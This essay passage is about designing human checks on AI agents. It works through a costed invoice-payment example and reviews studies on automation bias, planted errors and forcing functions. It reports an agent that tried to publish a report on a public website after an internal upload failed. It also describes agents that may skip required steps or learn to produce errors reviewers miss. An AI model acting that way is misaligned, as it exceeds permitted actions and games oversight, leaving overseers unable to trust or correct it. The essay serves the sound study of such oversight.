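A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and the user more to check. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and every command takes 5 seconds to read. A task with 20 commands has a 2% chance of including a dangerous one, and reading them all takes under 2 minutes. With 200 commands, the chance is 18% and reading takes about 17 minutes.

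Reading commands is also less useful if attention falls as it did among Anthropic's testers. If a user catches 17% of dangerous commands, reading every command saves time on average only if a missed dangerous one wastes more than about 8 hours. If she catches 5%, that threshold rises to about 28 hours. Reading can still be worthwhile if the agent could delete a company's database, but not if it could only spoil a draft. Both thresholds would be slightly higher if they included the time needed to deal with a command she catches.

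A user can wait and check an agent's finished work, but by then an early mistake may have affected everything after it. If the agent misunderstands the task 5 minutes into a 45-minute run, the user loses 5 minutes of its work by stopping it at once, but may lose nearly all 45 by finding out at the end. The user also has more to read at the end, and some errors leave no trace in the result. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website, but an automated check stopped it. If the agent had succeeded, someone who read only the report would have found nothing wrong.

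Anthropic's study suggests that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It mentions an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that a model could do tasks that would take a person about five hours. But the estimate means that the model succeeds at tasks of that length only about half the time, so it is poor evidence that users check too much.

Some users also run several agents at once. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A programmer with four agents has to divide her attention among them, much like the people in the flight simulator who had to fly the aircraft while watching the automation.

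## Setting a checking policy and making it easier to follow

A programmer with four agents can't read every command, so she has to decide beforehand which ones to read. Anyone who oversees a machine that produces more work than they can check has the same problem. The models and experiments described so far suggest a procedure:

1. List the errors the machine could make, and estimate the loss from each one if nobody finds it.
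2. Sort the work into types that staff can recognise in advance, and estimate how often the machine is wrong on each.
3. List the possible checks, time them, and plant some errors to see how many each check finds.
4. Decide whether the machine or its maker could behave differently because of the checks.
5. Set a rate for each type. If nobody responds to the checks, the cost threshold says to check either all cases of that type or none. If somebody does, the rate must be high enough to deter them.
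6. After a fixed period, compare the results with the estimates and adjust the rates.

*ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026) gives an example of such a list. Its researchers used an AI agent to review writings about software-testing certificates. Before starting, they drew up a table of errors the agent might make. One was a miscalculation, such as reporting that 70% of opinions were positive when the true figure was 47%. Another was misreading a source, which they guarded against by comparing the AI's paraphrases with the originals.

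### A thousand invoices a week

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a week. A software agent that it leases from a vendor reads them, decides whether they are correct and pays them. Staff time costs the company $30 an hour. The accounts manager sorts the invoices into three types:

| | New bank details | Deliveries of goods | Regular bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices a week | 50 | 250 | 700 |
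| Typical error | Paying a fraudster | Paying for goods that never arrived | Paying the wrong amount |
| Share the agent gets wrong | 1% | 1% if it looks up the delivery record, 8% if it doesn't | 0.5% |
| Loss if nobody finds the error | $4,000 | $100 | $40 |
| Loss if a check finds it | $100 | $20 | $10 |
| The check | Phoning the supplier | Comparing the invoice with the delivery record | Comparing the bill with the last one |
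| Cost of a check | $5 (10 minutes) | $3 (6 minutes) | $1 (2 minutes) |
| Share of errors the check finds | 90% | 90% | 80% |

She gets the error rates from a careful audit of past payments. To test how well the phone calls work, she plants 20 forged letters announcing new bank details, and stops the payments herself before any money moves. Her staff catch 18. In the other two cases, a clerk phoned the number printed on the forged letter.

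By the cost threshold, phoning is worthwhile if more than 0.14% of invoices with new bank details are fraudulent, so her staff should phone about all of them. Checking regular bills is worthwhile only if more than 4.2% are wrong, so they should check none.

Deliveries are different because the vendor can respond to her checks. It pays $0.50 each time the agent looks up a delivery record, so it could save money by having the agent skip this step. A check costs her $3, which is worth spending if the agent never looks up the record but not if it always does. Under the contract, the vendor refunds $5 whenever a check shows that the agent skipped the step. The vendor therefore saves money by skipping if she checks fewer than 0.50/5, or 10%, of these invoices. She announces that software will pick 20% of them at random for her to check.

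The expected costs per week, including staff time and losses from errors, are:

| | Check everything | Check nothing | Her policy | Check a random 20% of all invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank details | $495 | $2,000 | $495 | $1,699 |
| Deliveries | $820 | $2,000 | $364 | $364 |
| Regular bills | $756 | $140 | $140 | $263 |
| Total | $2,071 | $4,140 | $999 | $2,326 |

Her policy takes about 13 hours of staff time a week, compared with 57 for checking everything. Checking a flat 20% sample costs more than checking everything, because it misses most of the frauds and about 40% of its staff time goes to regular bills.

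These figures assume that the vendor configures the agent for this company alone, believes the announced rate, and can't predict which invoices she will check. They also assume that a check always shows whether the agent looked up the record and that staff work equally well at any volume.

Some of her estimates could be badly wrong without changing the policy. If her audit found two errors in 400 regular bills, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%, which is still well below 4.2%. The policy for deliveries is more sensitive to errors in her estimates. If the vendor really saves $1.25 by skipping a lookup, she would have to check more than 25% of deliveries to deter it. If she checked only 20%, the agent would skip every lookup, and deliveries would cost her about $1,860 a week before refunds, instead of $364.

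An agent may also adapt to checks without its maker intending it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes an AI's work towards looking correct to the people who judge it. If the vendor retrains the agent on her staff's approvals, the agent may get better at producing the kinds of errors they miss. Last year's measurement of the share of errors her staff catch would then be too high for this year's agent.

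### Reviewing the policy

Regular bills get no routine checks, so she needs another way to notice if the agent gets worse at them. Checking a sample of 100 a month costs about $25 a week. If the error rate had risen to 4.2%, the point at which checking is worth its cost, she would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error in the sample.

She should also turn each new kind of error into an automatic test. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent system in daily use and draws on an earlier study of 22 incidents in it. People looking at the output had caught about 70% of them. An audit based on past failures would have prevented no incident the first time, but would have blocked 87% of repeats. The system now tests its output every day for each known kind of plausible-looking failure, which leaves people free to look for new ones. These figures come from one small system,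 but the same division of labour makes sense for invoices. Once somebody has noticed a bill that was paid twice, software can check for other duplicate payments.

### Making checks cheaper

Suppose the company's software shows what has changed since a supplier's last bill, so that checking a regular bill takes 15 seconds instead of two minutes. Checking would then be worthwhile at an error rate above 0.52%, which is almost exactly the agent's rate. Ordinary software should produce this comparison, because a summary written by the agent may repeat its mistake.

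Showing people the evidence behind an answer can have a similar effect, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with AI help, and explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer and lets them trace each claim to its source paper. Six people with experience in food science tried it. Some found the cause of a discrepancy, such as the software matching a word in the question to the wrong food or disease. But users couldn't notice that a fact was missing from the evidence unless they already knew it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool made people more accurate.

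An explanation that doesn't make checking easier can do harm. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an explanation after an AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations also raised people's confidence in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A company should therefore judge explanations by how many planted errors people find with them, not by whether people like them.

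People can also check an agent's plan before it starts work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that some actions can't be undone by the time there is an output to review. A plan is short and comes early, so checking it takes less effort and can prevent more errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which users were better at verifying and steering a data analysis when it was broken into goals and assumptions they could edit.

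### Showing how sure the machine is

If the agent reports how confident it is in each answer, staff can check the answers with low confidence and skip the rest. This helps only if the agent is wrong more often when it reports less confidence.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the claim was right, then found out whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the confidence score related to whether the AI was right.

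When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. They had learned, for example, that 70% confidence usually meant a wrong answer. Other participants saw a confidence score that was higher when the AI was wrong. Near the end, 44% of them still did little better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

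The experiment made learning unusually easy. Feedback was immediate, and the score separated right from wrong answers so well that a user who made the best possible use of it could have been correct 97% of the time. The accounts manager may not learn about a wrong payment for weeks, so she should test the score herself by taking 100 invoices to which the agent gave a confidence score of 95% and counting how many it got right.

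Even an accurate confidence score may not change what people do. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that, in a simulated high-stakes decision, people who could see the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer.

### Making people think before they accept

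A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes a person stop and think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

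The analysis covers 199 people. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestion at once picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. Forcing also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still far below the 49% that people achieved on the same questions without AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

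Over all the questions, people got 57% of ingredients right with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people with a forcing function must have done worse when it was right, getting roughly 67% compared with 72% for those without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would increase the number of right answers only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable machine, forcing is useful mainly where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than doubting a right one, as with new bank details.

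Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not more difficult. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that, on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People who enjoy it less improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

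Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, reports that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an AI's plans. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before accepting the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither.

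In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changed steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. The researchers still conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, associated those questions with less accurate judgements than no questions. The researchers call the two analyses consistent, but the questions about assumptions rank best for accuracy in one and worst in the other, so one analysis may contain a coding mistake. Until someone resolves this, the study gives no good reason to add either kind of question. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by popularity.

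### Planting errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure whether a check works, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. It may also keep people alert when real errors are rare. The accounts staff see a real fraud about once every two weeks. If the manager plants two a week, they see five times as many frauds, real or planted, and after ten weeks she has 20 results to estimate the share they catch. The extra phone calls cost $10 a week.

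Such tests often show that people catch fewer errors than their employers might assume. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

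Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, changed some of an AI's scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, and asked 12 people with teaching experience how far they agreed with each score. Given an altered score and an unaltered one picked at random, the experts would agree less with the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can tell unreliable scores from reliable ones. But even with alterations this large, the experts would get nearly one comparison in four wrong, so a company would want a better check on its payments.

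Real errors may be harder to find than the planted ones, because the researchers had told the experts to verify the scores and left out errors that nobody could detect from the video alone. Planting errors also takes care, since the researchers had to discard eight of the 34 scores they altered as unsuitable tests, for example because the experts didn't agree on the right score.

There is less evidence that planted errors keep people alert. The students in Berlin who had experienced missed alarms in training lost most of their advantage after one more missed alarm. None of these studies followed people for months. Staff may also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if managers penalise them for missing one. Managers should therefore base new planted errors on the latest real ones.

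### Accountability and checks that find nothing

An employee who loses nothing when an error gets through has little reason to look for it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the invoice example, doubling the refund to $10 would halve the checking rate needed to deter the vendor, from 10% to 5%. But the refund can't reduce errors the vendor doesn't know how to prevent.

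Accountability is also useless if the person checking can't act on what she finds. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the European Union's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI into questions for companies that use AI in hiring, including how often somebody monitors the system, whether overseers can change its outputs in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones, and whether their corrections lead to improvements. If the answer to the last two is no, the overseer can be blamed for a bad decision she couldn't prevent.

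Adding a second person can spread the blame without finding more errors. Suppose the company requires two signatures for new bank details. If each clerk relies on the other, the first may catch 70% of frauds instead of 90%, and the second may catch half of the rest. Together they catch 85%, which is fewer than one careful clerk caught alone, and they use nearly twice as much staff time.

The company might also ask a clerk to approve each of the 700 regular bills with a click, so that somebody is responsible for every payment. This would take little time, but the clerk could get used to approving bills without reading them, as may have happened to Anthropic's testers. *Who Does What?* mentions similar "alert fatigue" among physicians. If the habit spread to checks of new bank details and halved the share of frauds that staff caught, the company would lose almost $880 more a week.

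A general warning that the agent can make mistakes is no substitute for removing needless prompts. In the US survey by Kelley and colleagues, people disliked such warnings and responded better to advice to check the results. The accounts manager can drop the prompts for regular bills. For new bank details, she can give more specific advice by having the screen show the phone number already on file, so that nobody calls the one on the forged letter.
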